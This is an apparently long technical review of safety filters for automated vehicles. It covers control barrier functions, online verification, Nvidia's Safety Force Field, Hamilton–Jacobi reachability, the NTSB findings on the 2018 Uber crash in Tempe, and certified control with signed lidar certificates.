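In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter*, Vörös, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the method to steering and tested it on a full-size experimental car with a human driver. The filter needs the driver's steering angle, the car's sideways position in the lane and its heading relative to the lane. Satellite positioning and motion sensors supplied the position and heading 200 times a second. The experiment used no camera, so it tested the control method but not the perception of lane markings.

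The safe set is based on the requirement that all four corners of the car stay inside the lane. The car is 1.8 m wide and the lane 3.5 m. This gives four inequalities in position and heading, which enclose a region with sharp corners. A CBF needs a smooth boundary, so the researchers straightened the region's sides and fitted the largest possible ellipse inside. The ellipse excludes some safe positions. When the car points straight ahead, its centre line can be 0.85 m from the middle of the lane before a wheel crosses the edge, but the ellipse allows only about 0.60 m.

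When the filter corrects only one command, a formula gives the solution to the optimisation in almost no computing time. The filter passes the driver's steering angle if it meets the CBF condition, and otherwise replaces it with the angle that just meets the condition. The counterpart of γ was 1 per second.

The tests took place on a closed track at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. Once the car reached the test speed, the software created a virtual lane around it. The driver could not see this lane and tried to steer out of it. The filter kept the car inside the lane at all three speeds, with sideways acceleration below 2 m/s², and returned control to the driver without a jolt.

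However, the car left the ellipse slightly in places, which the proof rules out. The vehicle model assumes that the tyres never slip sideways and that the wheels respond at once, whereas the real steering had some give and some delay. The gap between the ellipse and the lane edge absorbed the error. But that gap resulted from the need for a smooth boundary, not from a calculation of how wrong the model could be, so it is not guaranteed to be enough at motorway speed. The researchers say that higher speeds require a model with tyre dynamics and flexible steering. The proof also assumes that the front wheels can turn as far as necessary, which real wheels cannot do. Finally, the filter cannot distinguish a mistake from an intended lane change, so the paper leaves that judgement to other software.

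Two of the same researchers, from the Toyota Research Institute, also worked on *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026), which studies driving at much higher sideways forces and includes a tyre model and the friction of the road. Here h is a neural network trained to estimate how much room the car will keep if it steers and brakes as well as it can. Its inputs are the car's state, the road edges ahead and the friction. In each cycle, the filter tries 129 candidate commands and, from those that satisfy the CBF condition with γ = 3, picks the one closest to the driver's. If none satisfies the condition, a separate recovery policy takes over.

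The car stayed within its boundaries in every track session, both with a professional driver who was told to approach the edge and with an autonomous racing controller. The 99th percentile of acceleration was 0.99 g, close to the limit of the tyres. The method has no safety proof, because a trained network only approximates the true safe set, and Sahin and colleagues describe theirs as uncertified. They also measure the distance to the boundary from the car's centre of gravity, so a wheel may be outside even when the car counts as within bounds.

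### Object lists and an occupancy grid

A car in traffic has to avoid irregular objects as well as lane edges. Perception software usually reports objects as a list of boxes, each with a position, length, width and heading. A box fits a car well but leaves out an open door. An occupancy grid divides the surroundings into small cells and marks each as occupied or free. It can represent any shape but doesn't identify which cells belong to the same object. This is a problem for a CBF, which requires distances to individual objects.

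Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Control Revision Method for Autonomous Driving Safety*, combine boxes with occupied cells. Their software deletes every occupied cell that a box already covers and groups the rest into clusters. It then draws the smallest rectangle around each cluster and adds these rectangles to the list of boxes. In one simulated scene, this added a rectangle for an object sticking out of the back of a truck, and the car avoided it. Without that rectangle, the filter had no constraint for the object.

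Each box produces a constraint on acceleration and steering together. The function h measures distance so that the protected zone around an obstacle is an ellipse, normally longer lengthwise than sideways, and the constraint accounts for the obstacle's motion. Two further constraints keep the car between the road edges, because h increases as the car moves away from an obstacle, even if the car leaves the road. When another vehicle cut in from the side, a filter without road constraints steered the car onto the kerb to avoid it. In a ramp scenario, the road constraints reduced the largest sideways offset from 5.95 m to 2.84 m.

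Zhu and colleagues presented the method at the robotics conference ICRA in May 2025, after testing it in three simulators with three planners. They reported accident counts only for the test in the traffic simulator SUMO, on a route of about 1.1 km with randomly generated and deliberately aggressive traffic. Without the filter, the car crashed in all ten runs and was at fault in three. With it, the car crashed in four of ten runs and was never at fault.

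The drop from ten crashes to four is unlikely to be luck. The evidence that the filter reduced at-fault crashes is weaker. All three happened in the ten unfiltered runs, but if the filter made no difference, that would still happen about one time in ten. Four of the ten runs with the CBF filter also ended in a crash, which is far from the paper's goal of "absolute safety". The researchers also tested the filter on miniature cars, where it avoided a vehicle that cut in. Four overhead cameras tracked those cars, which made perception much easier than on a road.

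### When no command satisfies the constraints

The optimisation may have no solution if the barrier function does not account for the limits of the brakes. If h is the distance d, its rate of change is −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the CBF condition does not constrain braking. Steering has the same problem, because turning the wheels changes the car's heading first and its sideways position only later.

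The usual remedy is a high-order CBF, which applies the condition twice, with a constant for each step. For the stopped obstacle it gives

a ≤ p₁p₂d − (p₁ + p₂)v.

If both constants are 2, a car at 15 m/s need not brake until it is 15 m from the obstacle, but it needs 18.75 m to stop at 6 m/s². About 0.13 seconds after the first correction, the formula requires more than 6 m/s² and the optimisation has no solution. Even full braking from then on ends in an impact at about 7 m/s. If both constants are 1, braking starts at 30 m and never has to exceed 5.5 m/s². But this setting fails at 30 m/s, where it allows the car to start braking at 60 m although it needs 75 m to stop. The spare distance d − v²/(2b) avoids this problem because full braking satisfies its condition everywhere in the safe set.

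Xiao, Belta and Cassandras (2020) explain in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* that optimising for one short interval at a time can lead the car into a state where the next optimisation has no solution. They add a "feasibility constraint" that keeps the car away from such states and never conflicts with the existing constraints.

Constraints can also conflict, for example when a car on the left requires the filter to steer right and the road edge requires it to steer left. Zhu and colleagues build a separate feasibility constraint for each obstacle, which does not rule out a conflict between two obstacles or between an obstacle and the road edge. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) points out that even in linear systems, which are simpler, checking several quadratic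 CBFs one at a time does not show that a single command can satisfy them all. It also proves that, in these systems, if the condition for a single quadratic CBF cannot be met throughout the safe set at one value of γ, no other value of γ works, even with unlimited control force.

When no command satisfies all the constraints, the software still has to send one. It can loosen a constraint just enough to restore a solution, but then the safety guarantee no longer holds. It can also switch to an emergency stop, which is safe only if the car has kept enough room to stop.

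### A comparison of filters in simulated traffic

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (November 2026), Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee measured how much these failures matter. Learned policies drove 16 simulated vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at a junction without traffic lights, both mapped from real roads in Aachen, Germany. The researchers deliberately chose ten policies from early in training, which drove fast and crashed often. They tested each filter in 60 one-minute runs, with three random starts per policy on each map. All vehicles could brake at up to 6 m/s², and the filters corrected their steering and acceleration ten times a second.

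The filters fall into two groups. One-step filters apply a CBF condition to the clearances just ahead, using various approximations of the vehicles' shapes. The others simulate a fallback manoeuvre in which every vehicle brakes to a standstill along its route. In the researchers' own design, h is the smallest clearance during this manoeuvre, and each command may reduce h by at most a fixed fraction. Following the fallback never reduces h, so it always satisfies this condition and the optimisation problem always has a solution.

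In the table, the certified set contains the states from which the fallback would preserve every required clearance. Fallbacks are counted per 1,000 vehicle steps, and throughput is the number of vehicles that reach their exit each second.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One step, limits on offset from lane centre | 1.22 | 60 | – | 0.75 |
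| One step, exact shapes | 0.61 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One step, vehicles as discs | 0.47 | 60 | – | 1.04 |
| One step, smoothed distance between shapes | 0.38 | 60 | – | 0.91 |
| One step, exact distance between convex shapes | 0.25 | 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Fallback with fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Fallback, allowance split equally within each pair | 0 | 4 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Accept the command or brake fully | 0 | 0 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
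| New design, one computer for all vehicles | 0 | 0 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| New design, rounded vehicle shapes | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| New design | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Only the filters with a fallback manoeuvre avoided all collisions. The one-step filter with exact shapes and the new design differ only in how far they look ahead, and this difference accounts for 0.61 collisions per km. Rounding the vehicles' shapes caused no collisions. Every collision with a one-step filter came after a step in which the optimisation had no solution. The one-step condition allows the clearance to shrink by a fraction per step regardless of speed, so a fast vehicle may start braking too late.

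Two of the filters without collisions left the certified set in some runs, so they avoided collisions there partly by luck. Another, which either accepts a command or brakes fully, kept its guarantee but used the fallback about twenty times as often as the new design, with almost the same throughput. The main benefit of correcting a command gently is therefore that it spares passengers from sudden braking.

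These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated vehicles move exactly as the filter's model predicts, and every vehicle broadcasts its position and route without delay or error. All of them cooperate, and there are no pedestrians or cyclists. The guarantee covers only the moments when the filter runs, not the tenths of a second in between. Xu and colleagues designed the filter that performed best, although they tuned the other filters too and have published their code.

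They also replaced 1,264 human drivers in recorded roundabout traffic with policies trained further with the filter. The median journey fell from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds and there were no collisions, but the ride was about four times as jerky by the paper's measure. Most of the time saved came from entering the roundabout sooner. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating vehicle when it was 3.9 seconds away. The filtered policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds, and entered even if the other vehicle then had to brake. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it allows any entry after which all the vehicles could still stop in time.

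## Checking each plan against a fallback manoeuvre: online verification and Nvidia's Safety Force Field

The filters prevented every collision on the simulated roundabout, but every vehicle there broadcast its position and route. In ordinary traffic, a car doesn't get this information from human drivers, so it has to compute where they might go.

Software from the Technical University of Munich (TUM) checks a car's plans by predicting every position that other road users can reach while obeying traffic rules. The car may carry out a new plan only if the software has also found a fallback manoeuvre that avoids all those positions. The researchers call this online verification because the check runs while the car drives. Christian Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Markus Koschi and Matthias Althoff published the method in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. According to TUM's *Security software for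 autonomous vehicles*, the software looks three to six seconds ahead. Pek's doctoral thesis, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), describes each step.

### Predicting every legal movement

The software treats each road user as an object that can accelerate in any direction up to some limit. A real car cannot move directly sideways, so the predicted positions include every position the car could reach and some it could not. This overestimate errs on the side of safety, and the reachable positions can be computed quickly with a formula.

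The predicted area grows quickly. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, can brake or accelerate at 4 m/s², and never exceeds 14 m/s. It will cover between 8 and 12 m in one second and between 12.5 and 40 m in three, and sideways movement widens the area. Without more restrictions, the predictions for a few cars would soon fill the whole road.

Traffic rules supply those restrictions. Pek's rules, taken mostly from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, assume that drivers

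- do not reverse in a lane or leave the road,
- change only into lanes with the same direction of travel,
- stop accelerating at a set multiple of the speed limit, 1.2 in the experiments,
- keep a safe distance when they follow the automated car or merge in front of it.

The rules allow pedestrians to walk along a narrow strip at the edge of the road and to cross only at roughly a right angle. Leaving a rule out makes the predicted area larger, so an incomplete set of rules makes driving less convenient but no less safe. When somebody breaks a rule, the software drops that rule for that person and predicts a larger area from then on.

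### One cycle, and what happens when a check fails

In Pek's recorded traffic scenarios, a new cycle began every 0.6 seconds.

1. The nominal planner proposes a path up to 10 seconds long. It aims for comfort and usually takes into account only what others will most likely do.
2. The software predicts the area that each road user could occupy at each moment.
3. From these areas it computes a safe set, made up of states from which the car can still brake in time or swerve into a neighbouring lane.
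4. It takes the first part of the proposed path and searches for a fallback manoeuvre that starts where this part ends. The fallback must stay clear of every predicted area and finish in the safe set, either at a standstill in a permitted place or behind another car at a safe distance.
5. If the search succeeds before the cycle ends, the software stores the first part and its fallback, and the car drives the first part.

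If the search fails in the third cycle, for example, the car carries out the fallback from the second. That manoeuvre is still valid because the second cycle's prediction included everything other road users could legally have done since. The planner keeps proposing paths that branch off from the fallback, and the car returns to normal driving once one of them passes the check, so a failed check may cause no more than brief braking. The last fallback stays in a separate, redundant memory, so the car can also use it if the planner crashes or responds too late.

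The proof is the induction used for control invariant sets. The car starts at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put, and in each cycle it either finds a new fallback or keeps the old one. So the car causes no collision as long as everyone else moves within the predicted areas. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, add that after a collision one could show that the other party had broken a traffic rule. Both claims also require correct measurements and a car that follows its planned path.

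### Results in recorded traffic and on a test track

Pek recorded three situations in and around Munich with a BMW test car and then ran the method on the recordings. In the first, the car wanted to turn left across oncoming traffic and a cycle lane. Between 2.4 and 5.4 seconds into the scenario, the software could not rule out a collision, so the fallback held the car at the junction. Once a cyclist had gone by, the plan passed verification and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic. In the second, a lane change in dense traffic, the first fallback would have steered the car back into its original lane, but the car never needed it.

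The third situation shows the method's main weakness. A man looking at his phone walked along the pavement and then crossed in front of the car. The rules did not allow him to cross there, so the standard prediction would have left the road ahead of the car free. Pek had removed that rule for him in advance, and the car slowed down in time. He suggests that a separate prediction module could decide when to remove the rule, but the guarantee would then depend on that module detecting inattentive pedestrians.

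In these scenarios Pek limited pedestrians' acceleration to 0.6 m/s², so someone starting from a standstill covers at most 1.2 m in two seconds. A child who bolts at 2 m/s² would cover 4 m in the same time. Pek took a maximum walking speed from an industrial standard that, as he notes, concerns workers in production plants.

A full check took 177 milliseconds on average on a laptop-class processor, well within the 0.6-second cycle. Prediction took 29 milliseconds, computing the area in which the car could drive took 92, and computing the fallback took 56. To test whether safety depended on the planner, Pek also used one that ignored all other road users. The car still avoided every collision in the junction and pedestrian scenarios, although it braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction. However, the other road users' movements came from recordings, so they could not react to the simulated car.

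The track tests took place over two days in August 2018, at up to 15 m/s, with foam dummies as stationary obstacles. Moving cars and pedestrians were simulated. In some of the 127 tests, a deliberately bad planner produced random speeds and weaving paths towards a foam car, and the fallback stopped the real car just short of it or steered around it. In one test, the car strayed up to 2.25 m along the road from its planned position while carrying out a fallback. An error of that size would need its own safety margin, and Pek names disturbances as a subject for further research.

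Pek also measured how often the check would interfere with a human driver. The driver covered a 17 km route in afternoon traffic, and the software later tested whether the driver's command at each moment would have been safe to hold for six seconds. He reports the drive with the most interventions, which lasted 21 minutes. In that drive, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) failed.

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Justified? |
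|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Large uncertainty in the perception results | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | No |
| Optimisation software found no solution | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The low percentage makes the method look slightly better than it is, because 101 failures in 21 minutes is almost five a minute. But the failures came in clusters. All seven in the last row, for instance, happened when one vehicle turned into a car park, and the resulting fallback would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s. Better rules and maps are an obvious remedy for most of the unjustified failures. Pek also states that none of the 6,056 passed checks was wrongly passed, but this follows from his definition of safety and he did not measure it.

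The clearest comparison of driving with and without a safety check comes from a simulation by Pek, who trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results) and ran it on a three-lane motorway with about 50 other vehicles. When the check limited the policy to actions that kept the vehicle in the safe set, it had no collisions in ten runs of about 500 seconds each. Without the check, the same policy crashed in nine of the ten runs. The policy had been trained with the check on, so it had never had to learn to avoid collisions. The nine crashes therefore overstate how badly an ordinary learned policy would drive.

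### The Safety Force Field

Nvidia's Safety Force Field gives each road user a fixed fallback manoeuvre instead of searching for one. Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) call this the safety procedure in *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*. A car's procedure is to brake at least as hard as a set schedule requires while following its lane or, where there are no lanes, continuing straight or along its current curve. A pedestrian can have a different procedure, such as "run in any direction you like as fast as you are able".

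Each road user also has a limit on how hard it can brake. The movements it could make by braking anywhere between that limit and the gentlest braking the procedure allows cover a region of space and time that Nistér and colleagues call the claimed set. A parked car's claimed set is the space it occupies, at all future times. A fast car's claimed set covers a long stretch of road, but includes each part only for the times when the car could be there.

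Danger begins when two claimed sets touch. If two cars approach each other head-on at 15 m/s and their safety procedures brake at 6 m/s², each needs 18.75 m to stop, so their claimed sets touch when they are 37.5 m apart. Until then, neither has to act. If one car follows another at 20 m/s, with a safety procedure that brakes at 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s², the sets touch at a gap of 25 m. The RSS formula gave 40.4 m for the same values, entirely because it includes a half-second response time. Nistér and colleagues leave reaction time out of the basic rule and expect each manufacturer to add a margin for its own delays.

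When the sets overlap, the method measures by how much. This measure, the safety potential ρ, is zero without overlap and positive with it. One suitable choice adds up, for both cars, the time between the first overlap and a complete stop. If the two oncoming cars are only 30 m apart, their claimed sets meet after 1.4 seconds of braking, 1.1 seconds before each car would have stopped, so ρ is about 2.2 seconds. The rate at which ρ changes has one part for each car:

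dρ/dt = (∂ρ/∂x_A)·(dx_A/dt) + (∂ρ/∂x_B)·(dx_B/dt),

where x_A and x_B are the two cars' states. The first part depends on what car A does and the second on what car B does. Each car must choose a command that makes its own part at least as low as its safety procedure would. The safety procedure never makes a claimed set grow, so it never makes the car's own part positive. If both cars comply, ρ cannot rise from zero, and they do not collide.

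The software turns this into a limit on control by comparing combinations of steering and acceleration with the safety procedure and marking each as allowed or forbidden. A following car must brake. The car in front may do anything except brake harder than the agreed maximum, because slowing down does not reduce the overlap. A driver who cuts in too closely must steer back but need not brake, while the driver behind must brake and may also steer away.

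With several road users, the car must satisfy one such constraint for each. Some command always satisfies them all, because the safety procedure does. Filters based on control barrier functions often lack this guarantee. Treating braking and steering together also lets a car push diagonally into a crowded lane at low speed, which a rule that checks lengthwise and sideways distances separately, as RSS does, would forbid.

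The Safety Force Field contains no right-of-way rules. If a cyclist fails to yield, the car must brake even if it has a green light. Nistér and colleagues argue that collision avoidance should not depend on reading traffic lights and signs correctly, which is sensible because each extra input is another source of error. But without right-of-way rules, a car could stop in the middle of a junction and still satisfy every constraint, so yielding needs a separate layer. Their paper introducing the method supports it with a proof and drawings of typical situations, and does not measure how often the constraints interfere in real traffic or how many crashes they prevent.

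### States from which a collision can be forced

Both methods test prepared manoeuvres, so they can miss a way out. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability considers every manoeuvre the automated car could make and assumes the other driver does the worst they can. The relative state x describes the two vehicles by quantities such as their distance, relative heading and speeds. The unsafe set contains every state from which the other driver can force a collision within a given time, whatever the automated car does. From any state outside this set, the automated car can avoid a collision for that period.

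A value function V gives the smallest distance that will remain between the vehicles if the car makes its best moves and the other driver makes the worst ones. V is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. For the stopped obstacle, the best move is full braking, so V is the spare distance d − v²/(2b) from the earlier sections. At 15 m/s, V is 1.25 m when the car is 20 m from the obstacle and −0.75 m when it is 18 m away.

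For two moving cars there is usually no such formula, and a computer works backwards from the collision. It divides the states into a grid and starts by setting V in each cell to the present distance, which is negative where the vehicles overlap. It then repeatedly steps back by a short time Δt:

V_new(x) = min{ V(x), V(x) + Δt · max_u min_d [∇V(x) · f(x, u, d)] }.

Here u is the car's command, d is the other driver's, and f gives the resulting rate of change of the state. The expression in square brackets is the rate at which V changes. The car picks u to make this rate as high as possible, and the other driver then picks d to make it as low as possible. The outer minimum ensures that a state once found unsafe stays unsafe. As the steps become shorter, this procedure solves the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation, after which the method is named.

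The difficulty is the size of the grid. With 31 values for each variable, each added variable multiplies the work by at least 31. Four variables give 31⁴ cells, or about 920,000, five give 29 million, six 890 million and seven 27.5 billion. A model of two cars needs five variables (two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed), and more if it includes sideways sliding or a third vehicle.

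### A lane swap with a real car

Researchers have therefore usually computed V in advance and stored it as a table. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues did this for a full-size car with electronic steering in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (2020). In their test, two cars start side by side and must swap lanes within a limited time and distance, as when one joins a motorway while the other leaves it.

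Near the boundary of the unsafe set, earlier controllers of this kind switched to the best possible evasive manoeuvre and ignored the planner from then on. Leung and colleagues observed that several commands usually keep the car safe there. Their controller looks up V 100 times a second, works out which commands keep an escape available whatever the other driver does, and chooses the one that best follows the plan. The controller is a safety filter whose safe set comes from the table. In some trials it also had to keep the car clear of a roadside wall.

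The car avoided a collision even when the other car behaved dangerously, whether carelessly or deliberately. The controller was safer than one that only followed the plan, and it was smoother than the switching controller while being about as safe. The result is encouraging for close interaction between two cars, but it provides little evidence about dense traffic because the table covers only one other vehicle. Leung and colleagues also acknowledge that effects missing from their vehicle model weaken the guarantee.

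A stored table also fixes its assumptions in advance, so a table for dry roads is wrong on ice. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, address this by recomputing V while the machine moves. On a workstation graphics processor, their software solved a four-variable pursuit problem with 31 values per variable in 16 milliseconds and a standard three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds. The three-variable problem took about 15 milliseconds on an embedded computer small enough to fit in a robot. Such computations used to take minutes or hours. But the software handles at most four variables, one fewer than the simplest description of two cars requires, and its closed-loop demonstration used simulated quadcopters rather than road vehicles. Another approach is to learn the value function, as Sahin and colleagues did for their track car, but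 this gives up the proof. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) also combines reachability with learning.

### What others may do, and what perception may miss

Leung and colleagues criticise forward prediction, which online verification relies on, for ignoring the car's ability to react later. In three seconds, a car driving alongside could be almost anywhere in both lanes, and a single fallback fixed now would have to avoid that whole area. A driver can instead wait and swerve only if the other car does. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability accounts for such reactions, so it needs less room under the same assumptions.

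Pek's method keeps the predicted area manageable by assuming that the neighbouring vehicle will not cut in without a safe distance. This assumption is stronger, but a car can hardly drive in traffic without a similar one. Without it, a full Hamilton–Jacobi computation would classify the boxed-in motorway car from the RSS paper as unsafe, along with much ordinary driving. This problem did not arise in the experiment with two cars.

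| | Online verification | Safety Force Field | Hamilton–Jacobi reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about others | Any movement within physical limits and the chosen traffic rules | Each helps to reduce an overlap, and none brakes harder than the agreed maximum | Any movement within physical limits |
| Missed object | No predicted area, so the fallback may lead through it | No claimed set, unless other perception systems detect it | No relative state, so no limit |
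| Wrong class | Wrong speeds, accelerations and rules | Wrong safety procedure | Wrong model of the other's motion |
| Hidden area | Hypothetical road users at the edge of the field of view | Hypothetical road users at blind corners and behind parked cars | Only what designers add |

All three can allow for moderate measurement errors by enlarging the object or widening its range of speeds. Misclassifying the object is more serious. If perception classifies a pedestrian at the kerb as a post, online verification predicts that it will stay where it is, and the Safety Force Field gives it a claimed set that never reaches the road. The safety proof then doesn't cover the pedestrian stepping into the road.

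Hidden areas are easier to handle because the car can work out which areas its sensors cannot see. Suppose a parked van may be hiding a pedestrian who is 3 m from the car's path and could step out at 2 m/s. The pedestrian would need 1.5 seconds to reach the path, and a car braking at 6 m/s² can stop within that time from at most 9 m/s. This limit depends on the assumptions about the pedestrian. If the pedestrian's assumed speed were 4 m/s, the car could approach the van at only 4.5 m/s.

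An object in plain view that perception misses gets no such treatment. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the field of view. Nistér and colleagues propose three or more independent perception systems, each with its own set of allowed commands, and let the car do whatever the majority allows. This helps when one system fails, but if darkness or fog causes two of three systems to miss a pedestrian, the majority can allow a command that the third correctly rules out.

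## The Uber crash of 2018 and a monitor that demands evidence from perception

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 m away. That was almost four times the distance it needed to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed its software to use. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

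### The last 5.6 seconds

It was dark, but street lamps lit the dry road. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) in the right-hand lane, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The woman came from the left, more than 100 m from the nearest crosswalk. Uber's software sorted objects into four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle and "other". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's output from the car's recordings. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

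| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between staying put and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
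| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains the changing paths. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to travel along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay put. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. A few seconds of positions would have shown that the woman was walking across the road, but the software never kept her in one class for much longer than a second.

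Classifying the victim as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. Away from crosswalks, the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing, so it could predict a crossing only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Pek's traffic rules contained a similar assumption, which he removed by hand for the man with the phone in Munich. Uber had less excuse for this assumption, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing between junctions.

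When the software finally predicted a collision, another rule delayed braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited one second before responding. Uber had introduced this pause because it worried about false alarms. During the pause, the software could check whether the hazard was real and the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert her that the pause had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, which it started to do 0.2 seconds before the impact.

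The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (17 m/s). The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor.

Removing only the one-second pause would have helped very little. Uber also limited the increase in braking to 5 m/s² per second, so braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the car had 1.2 seconds left.

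### Correct arithmetic with the wrong inputs

According to the stopping-distance formula, the software's last chance to prevent the crash came about 1.5 seconds before impact. The car was then travelling at 43.8 mph (19.6 m/s) and needed about 27 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², roughly the distance it had left. At that moment the software classified the woman as a stationary "other" object partly in the lane and planned to steer past her on the right. Three tenths of a second later, the car still needed almost 27 m but had little more than 20 m.

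A safety filter would have done no better with the same inputs. Under both RSS and the Safety Force Field, a bicycle travelling along one lane does not restrict a car in the next. Given those inputs, the filter would have kept calculating, correctly, that the car was inside its safe set, until the woman was in the car's lane and no admissible action remained.

### The factory brake that Uber had switched off

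The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and that the brake module had no way to rank competing commands.

After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded in 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s).

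Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The results are also hard to reconcile with the system limits the NTSB lists. The pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph and could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph. The car was doing about 43.5 mph when the brakes would have come on, so any impact should have been at 15 mph or more. A physical test by the British organisation Thatcham Research gives Volvo's results some independent support. Thatcham drove the same model at the same speed towards a moving dummy with a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

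In Volvo's simulation, the factory system began to brake only 0.2 seconds before the point when Uber's software had recognised the emergency. The factory system's main advantage was that it braked immediately, so the crash was a failure of response as well as perception.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed and to treat crossing between junctions as a possible goal. It also removed the pause, let braking build up four times as fast and left Volvo's automatic braking system switched on. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it and did not hit her. Uber's engineers knew exactly which scene the software had to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle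 an unfamiliar one.

### Certified control

Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, conclude from the Uber crash and similar failures that self-driving cars fail by missing an obstacle or misreading the lane markings, and rarely by getting the stopping distance wrong. They cite a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements (occasions when a self-driving system stopped driving and a human took over). Perception errors directly caused 21% of them. Guajardo and colleagues add that perception may have played an indirect part in another 53%, which is a much weaker claim.

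Their group, from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, had already proposed a remedy called certified control. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) say that a safety monitor should be simple enough to verify, intervene whenever there is real danger, and not intervene otherwise. They argue that a conventional monitor can meet only two of these three requirements. In falling snow, for example, lidar picks up reflections from nearby flakes. A simple monitor that reacts to scattered reflections stops the car for snow, while one that ignores them may miss a motorcycle. Telling snow from motorcycles takes sophisticated software, which is hard to verify. They make the same objection to RSS, because it relies on the car's full perception system.

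In certified control, the main controller must find evidence that its next action is safe and give it to the monitor in a "certificate". This contains the proposed action, a selection of sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them, such as where the lane lines are. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but cannot alter or invent any. The monitor only checks the certificate, which is much easier than finding the evidence, and it brakes if a check fails.

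### The lidar certificate

A lidar reflection from 40 m away is evidence that nothing blocked the beam for 40 m. To show that the lane ahead is clear, the controller removes the reflections it attributes to snow and submits a set of the remaining points. The monitor checks three things:

- Every point is at least the car's stopping distance away.
- The points span the lane from side to side and from bottom to top.
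- The gaps between neighbouring points are no wider or taller than a set limit.

If an obstacle larger than the permitted gaps stands within the stopping distance, it blocks at least one of the beams used in the certificate, wherever it is in the lane. That beam could not have produced a reflection from further away, so the certificate would have to contain a false reading. This holds whatever the obstacle's class, so a change from "vehicle" to "other" would have made no difference.

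Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that their monitor's code carries out the checks correctly, and used a theorem prover to confirm the geometric step for up to about 100 points. The monitor has 32 lines of code. The controller has 2,162, including the libraries it uses, even though it only filters out snow.

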